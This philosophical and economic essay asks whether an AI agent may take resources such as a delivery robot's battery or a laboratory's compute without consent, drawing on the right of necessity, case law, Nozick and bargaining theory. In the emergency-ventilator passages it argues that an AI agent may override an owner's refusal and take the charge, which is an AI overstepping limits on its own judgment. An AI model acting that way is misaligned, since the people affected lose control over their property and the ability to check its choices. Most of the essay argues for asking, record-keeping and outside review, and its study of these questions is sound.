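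Grotius worries that people will abuse the exception, so he limits it. Someone in need must first appeal to a magistrate or ask the owner, may not take from an owner in equal need, and must return the thing or its value when he can. Grotius considers the objection that nobody owes anything for exercising his own right, and replies that the needy person never had a full right to the thing, only a permission that lasted as long as the necessity did.

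He also repeats Cicero's question of whether a wise man who is starving may take food from a man who is good for nothing. Cicero says no, because no one's life is important enough to justify breaking the general rule that keeps everyone safe. A more capable agent therefore has no greater right of necessity than a less capable one.

Mancilla (2012), in *Noncivil Disobedience and the Right of Necessity*, revived the right for people in extreme poverty. She draws on Grotius's successor Samuel Pufendorf and asks what exception reasonable people would build into a system of property that they all had to live under. She thinks they would allow someone to take what she needs, by force if necessary, if four conditions hold:

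- Her need is basic, meaning that her survival is at stake.
- She isn't to blame for her situation.
- The owner isn't equally needy, or nearly so.
- She has tried everything else.

Her example is a group of small farmers in Paraguay who faced famine after a drought in 2012, while trucks of soybeans for animal feed and biofuel passed their land. She argues that they could take the beans. She claims only that a taking which meets all four conditions is hard to dispute, not that every justified taking must meet them. In another article, *What the Old Right of Necessity Can Do*, she replaces blamelessness with a requirement that the taker violate no equally important moral interest. Neither list of conditions includes repayment.

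The emergency case seems to meet all these conditions, but the agent may not know enough to be sure. The robot could be carrying another patient's medicine. As Van Duffel notes, someone in need may be unable to tell whether taking something will leave its owner just as badly off. This is a good reason for Grotius's rule that one should ask first, because even an owner with no right to refuse may know something that changes what the taker should do.

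### A cabin and two docks

*Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (Feinberg, 1977) contains the best-known modern example. A hiker caught in an unexpected blizzard in the mountains finds a cabin that its owner has locked and boarded up for the winter. She breaks a window, stays for three days, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks she is plainly justified and plainly owes the owner compensation.

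The cabin's owner was absent, so he neither agreed nor refused. A Vermont case concerns an owner who did refuse. In November 1904 Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm arose. According to his complaint, he tied his sloop to a dock on Henry Putnam's island, and Putnam's servant untied it. The storm drove the sloop ashore and destroyed it, throwing the family into the water and injuring them. Putnam argued that even if all this was true, Ploof had no grounds to sue. The Supreme Court of Vermont, in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (1908), held that necessity justified mooring at the dock, so casting the sloop off was a wrong. A jury later found for Ploof, and the same court upheld the judgment in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry Putnam* (1910).

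An owner normally needs no reason to refuse, but Putnam's refusal had no force during the storm. The review *Can the Right of Necessity Be Both Personal and Political?* describes Mancilla's right similarly. A person in need has no duty to leave the property alone, and everyone else, including the owner, has a duty not to interfere. If the delivery company told the agent to leave the robot alone, but the patient had no other source of power, the agent could reasonably treat that refusal as having no force either.

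*Ploof* left open who pays for damage to a dock. The Supreme Court of Minnesota decided this in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910). The steamship *Reynolds* had finished unloading in Duluth, Minnesota, on a November night in 1905, in a wind of 50 miles per hour, and no tug would tow her away. Her crew kept her tied up, replacing each rope as it broke or frayed, and the waves threw her against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court found that the crew had shown good judgement and prudent seamanship, but it still made the ship's owner pay for the damage.

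The court held the ship's owner liable for the damage because the crew had deliberately used the dock to save the ship. The owner would have owed nothing if the ropes had broken without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, because the storm would then have caused the damage. The court compared the crew's choice to using a valuable cable that someone had left on the dock, which might be entirely justified, but the ship's owner would still have to pay for the cable. Two judges dissented. Justice Lewis thought that a dock owner who contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms, and he couldn't see why replacing a rope should make the ship's owner liable when using a stronger rope from the start would not.

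Older law did not always require payment. In Mouse's Case, which the Supreme Court of Vermont cited, a ferry carrying 47 passengers was in danger of sinking in a storm, and one of them threw another's casket overboard. The judges held that this was lawful and that the casket's owner had to bear the loss, unless the ferryman had overloaded the boat. One possible explanation for the difference is that the casket's owner was on board and throwing it over may have saved his life, whereas the dock owners in Duluth gained nothing from saving the *Reynolds*.

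### What the duty to pay shows

The hiker did nothing wrong on balance, so it is puzzling that she owes the owner anything. Feinberg explains the debt with a distinction from Thomson's *Self-Defense and Rights* (1977). To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate a right is to infringe it wrongly. The hiker infringed the owner's property right but didn't violate it. Feinberg thinks the duty to compensate is evidence for this description. If she had infringed no right, the owner might deserve her sympathy or charity, but she wouldn't owe him compensation.

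On the rival view, the owner's right never covered emergencies, so the hiker infringes nothing. Stated in full, the right would forbid anyone to enter his cabin without permission except to escape death, with a long list of further exceptions. Feinberg objects that no one has ever written out such a statement, and that we would have to admit we don't know what our rights are. The philosopher Shafer-Landau reports a further objection from Thomson, that rights specified this way explain nothing, because we would have to work out whether the hiker may enter before we could say what the owner's right was.

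Someone who holds the rival view can still explain the payment by fairness. The hiker benefited greatly from using the owner's things, so it is fair that she bears the cost. The Supreme Court of Minnesota made nearly the same argument when it stressed that the crew had preserved the ship at the dock's expense.

According to Frederick's *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013), Gerald Gaus thinks the owner's right changes during the blizzard into a right that the hiker not raid the cabin without paying. Frederick replies that a hiker who paid would then have infringed no right. But he thinks she owes amends because she wronged the owner, even though she was permitted to. Loren Lomasky similarly holds, according to Chapman's *Introduction* to a volume on compensatory justice, that a justified invasion of someone's rights leaves a moral imbalance that only compensation can correct.

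Both sides can explain the duty to compensate, so it can't settle this dispute. Some philosophers also deny that infringing a right always creates such a duty. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* argues that dropping this assumption is the best way to handle cases where someone blamelessly infringes a right.

The emergency case distinguishes the two explanations better than the cabin case does, because the agent takes the charge but the patient benefits. If compensation is owed because the agent infringed a right, the agent should pay, which in practice means its principal. If it is owed out of fairness to whoever bore the loss, the patient or the hospital should pay. If a stranger uses my electricity to save my neighbour's life, I should be reimbursed, but it is less obvious whether the stranger or the neighbour should pay me.

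The views also differ on what the company is owed. On the fairness view, the company has no complaint once someone has paid for the electricity and the delay. On Thomson's view, the agent also owes the company an explanation, because it acted against the company's right.

### Why payment does not license every taking

If the hiker may take what she needs and pay afterwards, a rich agent might ask why it can't take whatever it wants and pay afterwards. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes a person's rights as a boundary around her, which others cross if they act on her or her property without her consent. He asks why a society should forbid any crossing for which the victim gets full compensation, meaning enough to leave her as well off, by her own preferences, as if it had never happened.

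Nozick argues that a society has reason to prohibit some acts, rather than allow them with compensation, partly because people fear them. Suppose a man tells you that he may break your arm next month, and that he will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would probably spend the month afraid. If he breaks your arm, he could pay you extra for the fear, but many people who are afraid will never be attacked, and nobody will pay them. They can't charge any particular attacker either, because what frightens them is that such attacks are allowed.

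An AI agent that immediately paid the exact value of what it took would remove some of this fear. Losing a night's compute isn't painful in the way a broken arm is, and a laboratory that was repaid in full by morning might not mind much. But it would have to trust the agent's valuation, which a less capable owner can't easily check. Laboratories that had lost nothing would still have to plan for the possibility. Some takings, such as draining the battery of a child's insulin pump, would remain frightening however much the agent paid.

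Nozick's other main reason is that allowing every compensated taking would divide the benefits of exchange in a way he calls unfair and arbitrary. Suppose a laboratory would rent out a night's compute for $400 or more, and an agent would pay up to $900. If they bargain, they will settle between those figures and both gain. If the agent takes the compute and pays full compensation, it pays $400, the laboratory gains nothing, and the agent keeps the whole $500 gain. Allowing every such taking is like making every owner sell at the lowest price she would accept.

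More accurate compensation makes this problem worse. An agent that estimates the laboratory's minimum poorly might overpay and leave it some of the gain, but an agent that knows the minimum exactly will leave it nothing. Competition would help, since an owner who knows that others would pay $800 loses more than $400 when someone takes her compute. The agent could also pay the price that bargaining would have produced, which Nozick calls market compensation. He thinks the best way to discover that price is to let the parties bargain. A very capable agent might predict the price well, but its prediction would include any advantage the agent has as a bargainer, and the owner would lose the chance to hold out for more.

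An agent that can compensate the owner exactly and immediately usually doesn't need to take the resource. If it can hand over an equivalent hour of compute at once, it could have used that hour itself, and if it can pay, it could usually have rented compute from someone willing. It needs this particular owner's resource only when time or place matters, as when the robot is outside the ward and the nearest spare battery is ten minutes away.

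Nozick is willing to permit some crossings without consent, with compensation, if people don't fear them and prior agreement is impossible or too costly. People cause accidents, and they often can't know in advance whom their actions will affect. If a society punished every such crossing, people would live in fear of punishment for things they never meant to do. In other cases, finding the owner and negotiating would cost far more than paying her afterwards. The hiker's case meets both conditions, since she can't find the owner in a blizzard and cabin owners don't worry much about lost hikers.

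This exception depends on how hard it is to reach agreement, so an agent's ability to pay doesn't widen it. An agent that can find the owner, draft terms and transfer money in a second has a weaker excuse for not asking than a hiker in 1974 had. For such an agent, the exception covers only cases where the owner can't be reached in time or there are too many owners to ask.

Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights*, complains that Nozick supplies neither a theory of rights nor a clear picture of why redistributive taxation violates them. Nozick's case against compensated takings is less open to this complaint, because it relies on fear and on an unfair division of gains, which someone with no theory of rights can recognise. But these reasons depend on the facts, and would have little force if a taking frightened nobody and the agent paid what the owner would have got by bargaining. The owner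 could still object that the decision was hers, but that objection rests on her right to refuse, not on Nozick's account of compensation.

### Necessity and a very capable agent

A nurse on a ward may notice one failing ventilator, but an agent that monitors every hospital in a country might notice dozens of emergencies a day and predict others that no person could foresee. If it took batteries from delivery companies each time, those companies would be making up for the hospitals' lack of spares. Even if they were fully repaid, they would have to run their business around the interruptions.

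Grotius mentions a law of Solon's under which a man could draw water from his neighbour's well only after digging forty cubits down on his own land without finding any. Plutarch explained that Solon wanted to help people in need without encouraging laziness. A hospital whose agent drains a passing robot's battery every week would fail this test, because it has not first tried to secure its own power.

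Predicted emergencies are harder. Suppose the agent forecasts that a power failure in three weeks will kill patients unless it takes over a company's batteries today. Aquinas's condition that the need be manifest and urgent would rule out the takeover, since only the agent can see the danger and there are three weeks to persuade someone. Course material from Pomona College (2015) quotes an early modern writer who draws a similar line. He allows a starving man to take enough meat for one meal, but not to steal an ox to avoid starving for a month.

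Under this condition, if the forecast is right and nobody believes it, patients will die whom the agent could have saved. But if an agent may act on dangers only it can see, no one else can check whether it is justified, and most large takings could be presented as preventing some future disaster. Mancilla does extend the right beyond sudden emergencies to chronically deprived people. Critics worry that this would damage the social order and leave everyone worse off, including the poor. According to *Can the Right of Necessity Be Both Personal and Political?*, she responds by asking why the needy should give up their subsistence to protect the status quo. That response is much stronger for a hungry farmer than for an agent that has money and can make its case to a hospital or a government.

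The agent also judges whether its own taking is necessary. Every version of the right has this problem, and writers have disagreed about who should judge instead. Grotius sends the needy person to a magistrate if there is time. Pufendorf, according to Van Duffel, let owners decide whether a poor person deserved relief, even in cases of necessity, although owners have an interest in refusing. In Ploof and Vincent, courts decided afterwards on evidence that both sides could dispute. An agent can make such review easier by recording what it knew, which alternatives it considered and whom it tried to contact. Review is weakest when the agent's reasons are too complicated for a court to follow, which is another argument for limiting necessity to dangers that other people can recognise.

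The last-resort requirement is also stricter for a more capable agent. One witness in Vincent testified that the crew could have moved the *Reynolds* into a slip. The Supreme Court of Minnesota said the crew were "not required to use the highest human intelligence", only ordinary prudence and care. That standard is sensible for sailors in a storm, but an agent that can search hospital inventories, call an engineer and reroute power in the time a nurse takes to cross the room has alternatives that the nurse lacks. If one of them would work, the agent doesn't need the robot's battery, even though a nurse in the same position might.

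Criminal law has changed in a similar way. Coca-Vila (2023) reports in *On the Necessity Defense in a Democratic Welfare State* that Western courts now hardly ever accept necessity as a defence, because a welfare state almost always offers a legal alternative. But that alternative has to work in time, and a patient with two minutes of power left can't wait for an office to open.

The alternative most often open to a capable agent is to ask. If the delivery company uses an AI agent with authority to release a robot's charge, the hospital's agent can ask it and get an answer in milliseconds. If the company agrees, the transfer is consensual and the hospital's agent doesn't need to rely on the right of necessity. The company may instead refuse for a reason such as the insulin in the robot's hold, and the hospital's agent would then have to look elsewhere. If the company refuses just to avoid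 a late delivery, the hospital's agent may take the charge, but only as much as the ventilator needs until other power arrives, and someone must pay the company.

People answer more slowly. If only a human manager can release the charge and she is asleep, the agent is in nearly the same position as the hiker, however fast it can send a message. The company could prevent this by publishing terms on which hospitals may draw power from its robots in an emergency. The agent would then already have the company's permission.

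## What requiring consent costs, with a worked example

When consent is required, the holder may block a transfer that would have done more good than harm, either by refusing or by demanding too much in return. A right to refuse does serious harm only if this happens often. Asking itself seems to lose almost nothing when an agent can get permission in milliseconds.

### When everyone can be paid to agree

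In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006) study software agents that exchange indivisible resources by agreement, with side payments where necessary. An agent accepts a deal only if it ends up better off after paying or being paid. Endriss and colleagues prove that payments can make a deal acceptable to everyone if and only if the deal raises total welfare, which is the sum of what the agents' holdings are worth to them.

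The proof takes a few lines. Let *g*(*i*) be agent *i*'s gain from the deal before any payment, and let *p*(*i*) be what it pays, where a negative payment means that it receives money. The payments add up to zero. If everyone accepts, *g*(*i*) is greater than *p*(*i*) for each agent, so the sum of the gains is greater than the sum of the payments, which is zero. Any deal that everyone accepts therefore raises total welfare. Conversely, suppose a deal among *n* agents raises total welfare by *G*. Charge each agent

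*p*(*i*) = *g*(*i*) − *G*/*n*

These payments add up to *G* − *G* = 0 and leave each agent *G*/*n* better off, so everyone accepts.

If a laboratory would rent out a night's compute for $400 or more and an agent would pay up to $900, a deal creates $500 of value. At a price of $650, each gains $250. If the laboratory instead valued the night at $900 and the agent valued it at $400, they could not agree on a price, but taking the compute without consent would lower total welfare. In this setting, requiring consent prevents only inefficient transfers.

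Endriss and colleagues also show that agents can make acceptable deals in any order without getting stuck, because there is always an acceptable deal that leads to the best allocation. That deal may be complicated, though. In one of their examples, an agent holds two items that together are worth 7 to it and 8 to another agent. If it handed over only one item, it would lose at least 4 in value and the other agent would gain only 3, so they have to trade both at once.

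Two-party deals can also fail to reach the best allocation. Suppose three laboratories each hold one block of processors. Laboratory A can't use its own block and needs B's. B could work equally well with its own block or C's, and C with its own or A's. If A and B swap, A can work but B can't, so still only two laboratories can work, and the other two-party trades are no better. All three can work only if A takes B's block, B takes C's and C takes A's. The authors prove that, for any deal that doesn't split into separate deals among different agents, there are cases where the best allocation can't be reached without it. If each resource is worth the same to an agent whatever else the agent holds, trading one item at a time is enough.

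A much more capable agent might be the only one to notice the circular trade. It could then propose the trade and wouldn't need to impose it, because some set of payments would leave all three laboratories better off.

Hargreaves Heap and Ismail's *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (2022) reaches a similar result without side payments. Players start from a given outcome and take turns proposing others, but no one may settle on an outcome that makes another player worse off than the current point of reference. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both defect and 3 each if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. If play starts from mutual defection, the rule forbids settling on an outcome where only one player defects, so farsighted players end up cooperating. Play under the rule always ends where no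 one can gain without someone else losing. But every such outcome can result from some starting point, so the rule doesn't determine who should have what to begin with.

The proof about side payments measures welfare by what agents would pay. In the laboratory case, the patients may have no money and the research no sponsor, so a transfer could relieve a great deal of suffering even though nobody could pay the rival to accept it. Better bargaining wouldn't answer this objection, because it concerns whose needs count. The proof also assumes that agents find every deal that would benefit them all. Endriss and colleagues warn that agents who don't know one another's valuations may understate their interest to get a better price, and so miss some of these deals.

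### When each side hides what it would accept

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that this problem has no complete solution. They consider a seller with one object and a single possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to itself, but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. If the ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no bargaining procedure can meet all these conditions:

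- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and never when the seller does.
- Both parties do best by reporting their values honestly.
- Neither party, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part. This is the participation constraint.
- No outsider puts in money.

The theorem also covers haggling, because a broker could ask each party for its true value, carry out whatever strategy that party would have used, and reach the same result.

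A buyer will understate its value if doing so pays better than honesty. To make honesty the best choice for both buyer and seller, a fully efficient procedure has to give each of them, on average, the whole gain from trade. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, that gain averages 1/6, counting encounters without a trade as zero. Together they would need 1/3, so an outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6, which is the subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate.

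Without a subsidy, the best voluntary procedure in this uniform case transfers the object only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied one game that achieves this. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. A seller with value *v* asks for 2*v*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.583 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they don't trade, even though a trade could have benefited both.

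The theorem has limits. If the seller's value is always 1 or 4 and the buyer's is always 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites a series of papers showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A taker that needs some compute, rather than one particular laboratory's compute, is often in a market with many buyers and sellers.

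Fully efficient trade also becomes possible if the parties can't refuse to take part. Under the expected-externality mechanism, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet devised, each party receives the average effect of its own report on the other, and pays the other's equivalent amount. Let *h* be the holder's reported value and *t* the buyer's. In a symmetric version of the uniform case, the buyer pays the holder

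1/4 + (*t*² − *h*²)/2

whether or not the object moves. A holder who exaggerates keeps the object more often but receives less money, and she does best by telling the truth. The object then always goes to whoever values it more. But a holder with a value of 1 keeps her object and still pays 1/12 on average for having taken part. Every holder with a value above about 0.59 expects to lose, so she would stay out if she could.

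Compulsion can therefore secure transfers that no voluntary procedure would, which is a reason to limit the right to refuse. It doesn't follow that one agent may take what it likes. Buyers with values below about 0.41 also expect to lose under this mechanism, so it must be compulsory for them as well as for holders. The mechanism also relies on the holder's own report of what the object is worth, whereas an agent that takes without asking relies on its own estimate.

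### Property rules and liability rules

Lawyers face the same problem when they decide how to protect an owner. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) introduced the distinction between property rules, which let an owner refuse any price, and liability rules, which allow a taking at a price set by a public body. Inalienability rules, the paper's third category, forbid even a willing owner to sell. The same house can come under all three: its owner can refuse a private buyer, the government can take it with compensation, and a sale she makes while drunk is void.

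"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" uses an imaginary tract of land called Guidacres to explain why a society would need liability rules. A thousand people own one parcel each, and each values it at $8,000. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would pay $100 each to turn the tract into a park. The park would be worth $10 million to the citizens and cost the owners $8 million. But each owner may ask for more than $8,000 to capture part of the $2 million surplus, and if their demands add up to more than $10 million, the town won't buy. Some citizens may also claim not to care about the park, hoping that others will pay for it. A public valuation solves both problems, because the town can take each parcel at a set price without the owner's consent and tax each citizen for the park.

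The price may be wrong, because a neighbour's sale at $10,000 doesn't show that an owner who asks for $12,000 is bluffing. He may love the place. Calabresi and Melamed accept that eminent domain, the government's power to force a sale of land, pays too much or too little for this reason. They recommend liability rules where bargaining over a price would be impossible or would cost more than the errors of a public valuation. Accidents are the clearest example, since no driver can negotiate in advance with everyone he might hit.

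Holdouts are less of a problem with compute than with land. The town needs every parcel in Guidacres, but an agent that needs a thousand processors can usually rent them from someone else if a few owners refuse. An agent that takes compute and pays what it estimates the compute is worth isn't applying a liability rule, because under a liability rule the taker doesn't set the price.

Later writers disagree about how far liability rules should extend. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, defend liability rules for important kinds of pollution and similar harms, even when courts know little about how much harm was done. They also explain why the law generally protects possessions with property rules. Hylton (2005), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again*, quotes Kaplow and Shavell as doubting the usual view that property rules are best whenever transaction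 costs are low. Their reason, given in *Do Liability Rules Facilitate Bargaining?* (1995), is that bargaining may fail, and a liability rule then still lets the resource move, which they call the better outcome.

Epstein (1997), in *The Clear View of The Cathedral*, observes that the choice of rule would hardly matter if bargaining and litigation were costless, because owners and buyers could exchange endless offers instantly and courts could value everything accurately. The dispute is therefore about whether failures of bargaining or failures of courts are worse in practice. According to Hylton, Epstein thinks property rules generally work better, except where owners hold out or where one buyer and one seller can deal only with each other.

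Hylton largely sides with the older view because only property rules protect what a thing is worth to its owner. Without that protection, owners invest less, spend more on guarding what they have and plan less far ahead. If the parties can easily meet but often fail to agree, he would weigh those losses against the losses from failed bargains. He also reports Henry Smith's argument that information about property's value is expensive to produce, and that property rules let the people who produce that information keep the reward.

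If courts set damages for taking possessions too low, a car's owner could pay one taker to go away, but another would soon arrive. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that she wouldn't bother paying, so people who value the car less than she does would take it. In *Exchange Efficiency with Weak Ownership Rights* (2016), Bar-Gill and Persico reply that anyone who took the car would face later takers too, which makes taking it less attractive.

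In their example, an asset is worth 10 per period to its owner. A taker who would get 8 per period from it arrives in the first period, and one who would get 7 arrives in the second. Anyone who takes the asset pays only 3. If the owner bargains with each taker and they split the gain equally, the owner pays the first taker 10 and the second 5.5, and keeps the asset throughout. This result is efficient because the asset stays with the agent that values it most, but that agent keeps only 4.5 of the 20 the asset produces over the two periods.

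The model's outcome is also efficient only if agents who value an asset more aren't at a systematic disadvantage in damages or bargaining. An abler agent that bargains much better but values the asset less could break this condition. The model also requires a strong state to enforce the payments, unlike economists' models of a "jungle", in which stronger agents simply take what weaker ones have.

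An owner might also take her resource back. *Legal Entitlements as Auctions* points out that analyses of liability rules have mostly assumed she can't, which gives the taker the protection she lacked against losing it without consent. An agent that defends taking resources if it pays for them should be willing to let others take from it on the same terms.

### Paying by estimate

The following example shows roughly how well an agent would do if it took compute whenever it thought its own use was more valuable, and paid the holder its estimate of the holder's loss. The arithmetic is this report's own.

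A night's compute is worth *h* to the holder and *t* to the taker. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The taker knows *t*, estimates *h*, and takes the compute if *t* is higher than the estimate. Taking it changes total value by *t* − *h*, since the payment only moves money between them. Encounters in which the taker doesn't take the compute count as zero.

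- **It knows *h* exactly.** It takes with probability 1 − *h*, and the gain then averages (1 − *h*)/2. The expected gain is (1 − *h*)²/2, which averages 1/6 over all holders.
- **It knows only which half of the range *h* lies in.** In the lower half it estimates 1/4, takes three times in four and gains 5/8 − 1/4 = 3/8 on average, which makes 9/32 per encounter. In the upper half it estimates 3/4, takes one time in four and gains 7/8 − 3/4 = 1/8, which makes 1/32. The average of the two is 5/32.
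- **It knows only the average.** It pays 1/2 and takes half the time, gaining 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, which makes 1/8 per encounter.
- **It trusts an estimate that is pure noise.** The estimate is a random number from 0 to 1, so a taker with value *t* takes with probability *t*. The gain averages *t* − 1/2, because the estimate carries no information about *h*. The average of *t*(*t* − 1/2) is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.
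- **It always takes.** The average gain is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, whatever it pays.

The best voluntary procedure trades whenever the difference *d* = *t* − *h* is at least 1/4. A difference of *d* has density 1 − *d*, so the expected gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 0.141. Taking gains more than this if the taker knows which half of the range the holder's value lies in (5/32, or about 0.156), but less if it knows only the average (1/8, or 0.125).

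The voluntary procedure also leaves no holder worse off. Taking leaves the holder worse off whenever the taker's estimate is below *h*. A taker that knows which half of the range *h* is in pays the midpoint of that half, so it underpays in half of its takings, by 1/8 on average. A taker that knows only the average also underpays in half of its takings, but by 1/4 on average. The taker that trusts noise underpays when its estimate is below both *h* and *t*, which happens in a third of encounters. It takes in half of encounters, so two-thirds of its takings leave the holder worse off.

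An estimate is calibrated if it is right on average, so that holdings the taker values at 0.3 are worth 0.3 on average to their holders. With a calibrated estimate *m*, the expected gain is (1 − *m*)²/2. Averaging over all the estimates the taker might make gives

average gain = 1/8 + Var(*m*)/2

where Var(*m*) is the variance of the estimates. A calibrated taker beats 9/64 only if this variance exceeds 1/32. Holders' values have a variance of 1/12, so its estimates must account for more than three-eighths of the variation in what holders really lose.

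The taker that trusts noise has as little information about *h* as the taker that knows only the average, so the fall in combined gain from 1/8 to 1/12 comes entirely from poor calibration. But the taker's own profit rises to 1/6 per encounter, because it takes most often when its estimate is too low, while holders lose 1/12. A taker that knows every value exactly also makes 1/6 and pays the same prices equally often, so a taker can't tell from its own accounts that its estimates are worthless. It needs evidence of what holders actually lost.

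A taker that sets its own price also has a motive to underestimate the holder's loss. If the taker that knows only the average loss paid 1/4 instead of 1/2, its profit would rise from 1/8 to 9/32, while the total gain would fall from 1/8 to 3/32. An outside body should therefore set the price, based on the holder's loss. Polinsky and Shavell's *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* shows why a price based on the taker's gain is riskier. Suppose the compute is worth 0.9 to the holder and 0.2 to the taker. If a court charges the taker for its gain but estimates that gain at 0.19, the taker goes ahead, whereas a charge for the holder's loss would deter the taker even if the court estimated the loss at only 0.85.

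To compare taking with making an offer, suppose each taker instead makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at the price it expects to profit from most. If it knows *h*, it can offer very slightly more, and the holder accepts. If it knows only the average and the range, it offers *t*/2, and the expected gain is 3*t*²/8, which averages 1/8 over all values of *t*. If it knows which half *h* lies in, the average gain is 1/4 for the lower half and 1/32 for the upper, or 9/64 overall. If it trusts an estimate that is only noise, it offers that estimate, and a deal follows only when the estimate lies between *h* and *t*. This happens one time in six, with an average gain of 1/2, so the overall average is again 1/12.

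| What the taker knows | Gain from taking | Gain from an offer | Takings that leave the holder worse off | Holders' average result from takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value | 1/6 | 1/6 | None | 0 |
| Which half of the range | 5/32 | 9/64 | Half | 0 |
| Only the average | 1/8 | 1/8 | Half | 0 |
| Nothing, but trusts noise | 1/12 | 1/12 | Two-thirds | −1/12 |
| Always takes, paying 1/2 | 0 | n/a | Half | 0 |

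Taking does better than an offer in only one row, by 1/64. Even when the taker is calibrated, holders as a group gain nothing from takings, which is the division of benefits that Nozick called unfair. No offer leaves a holder worse off, because she can refuse it. A fixed price of 1/2 that either side may refuse also gives a gain of 1/8. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) shows that if the median seller's value is below the median buyer's, private information destroys at most half the possible gains.

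A different distribution would change the figures, and the example leaves out the time it takes to make an offer and the problem of holdouts. Where those matter, as in Guidacres, taking could have a much larger advantage. Ayres and Goldbart argue in *A Critique of 'Tangibility' as the Basis for Property Rules* that well-informed courts could set damages so that takers take only when it is efficient. The example supports their argument if the courts' information is good enough.

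### When holders know that estimates set the price

The example assumes that holders don't try to influence the estimate. Once they know that it sets the price, they have a reason to.

Suppose the taker asks each holder what her compute is worth and believes the answer. A holder who claims *r* gains *r* − *h* if the taker pays it, which happens with probability 1 − *r*. Her best claim is (1 + *h*)/2, so if the night is worth 0.4 to her, she claims 0.7. The taker then leaves the compute alone in many cases where it would have used it better, so the average gain falls from 1/6 to 1/8, no better than if the taker had known only the average value to holders. The holder is in effect naming a price, so she has also regained the right to refuse.

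If the taker discounts every claim to allow for exaggeration, it will underpay honest holders and teach them to exaggerate too. If it always takes the compute and pays whatever the holder asks, she will ask for the maximum. The expected-externality payment avoids this by making a high claim costly, but it works only because she can't opt out.

A taker could instead judge how much holders value their resources by watching what they do. But if it treats idle processors as a sign of low value, laboratories will run pointless jobs to look busy, and the electricity bills will add to the cost of the arrangement. An honest laboratory that keeps processors idle for emergencies would be the easiest to underpay.

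Market prices are harder for any one owner to manipulate, so an agent could pay the going rental rate for every processor it took. But a laboratory with nothing to run would receive the same rate as one three days from finishing a month-long experiment, even though the second would lose much more.

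## What a stronger agent gains and loses by taking

A holder can bargain, exaggerate or demand the market price only if something stops the taker from simply taking the resource, as a court or a good password can. Without such protection, a much stronger agent could take whatever it wanted, and only its own interests or its conscience would restrain it. Economists have mostly studied restraint by self-interest, often using kings and bandits as examples.

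### When the goods already exist

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes an economy without property rights. The stock of goods is fixed, and everyone knows how the agents rank in strength. A stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without losing anything, but each agent can consume only a limited amount. In a jungle equilibrium, no agent wants anything that it could take from a weaker agent or from the goods that nobody holds.

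Suppose a strong, a middling and a weak agent share three machines, and each agent can use only one. The machines are worth different amounts to each of them:

| | Fast machine | Large-memory machine | Old machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Middling agent | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Weak agent | 8 | 9 | 1 |

At first the strong agent holds the large-memory machine, the middling agent the old one and the weak agent the fast one. The strong agent takes the fast machine and abandons its own. The middling agent then takes the large-memory machine, from the weak agent if necessary, and the weak agent ends up with the old machine. Nobody can now do better by taking from someone weaker. The result would be the same however the machines were first assigned.

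This outcome is Pareto efficient: no other allocation makes one agent better off without making another worse off. The strong agent has its favourite machine, so any change that doesn't harm it must leave that machine where it is. The middling agent has whichever of the other two it prefers, so it must keep that one, which leaves the old machine for the weak agent. Piccione and Rubinstein prove the general result by working down the ranking in the same way, assuming that each agent has a single best choice from whatever stronger agents leave.

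However, the machines are worth only 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 in total under this outcome, the lowest figure for any of the six ways to hand them out. The highest is 19. The strong and weak agents would also have agreed to swap machines at the start, since each preferred the other's. The swap would have given the strong agent the same fast machine, so it gained nothing extra by taking. Taking gave the middling agent 1 more than the swap would have, and left the weak agent with 1 instead of 9.

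The outcome of the swap is also Pareto efficient, so Pareto efficiency alone is not grounds for condemning or justifying taking. The move from the starting point to the jungle outcome wasn't a Pareto improvement, because the weak agent went from 8 to 1. In a version where each agent can use one house, Piccione and Rubinstein show that every efficient allocation is the jungle equilibrium for some ranking of strength. They wrote the paper partly to "uncover some of the rhetoric hidden in standard economic theory", in which economists often praise markets for being efficient.

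The result depends on what the agents can trade. Suppose they also had money that nobody could seize. The middling agent could then buy the fast machine that the strong one had taken from somebody else. Both would gain from the sale, so the jungle outcome would no longer be efficient.

The model also depends on a limit to how much each agent can consume. Without one, the strongest agent takes everything. Piccione and Rubinstein defend the limit on the grounds that people can physically consume only so much, but an AI agent might have a use for every processor it could get. The model leaves out what agents lose by using force, and it assumes that goods exist before anyone takes them.

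### When someone has to make them

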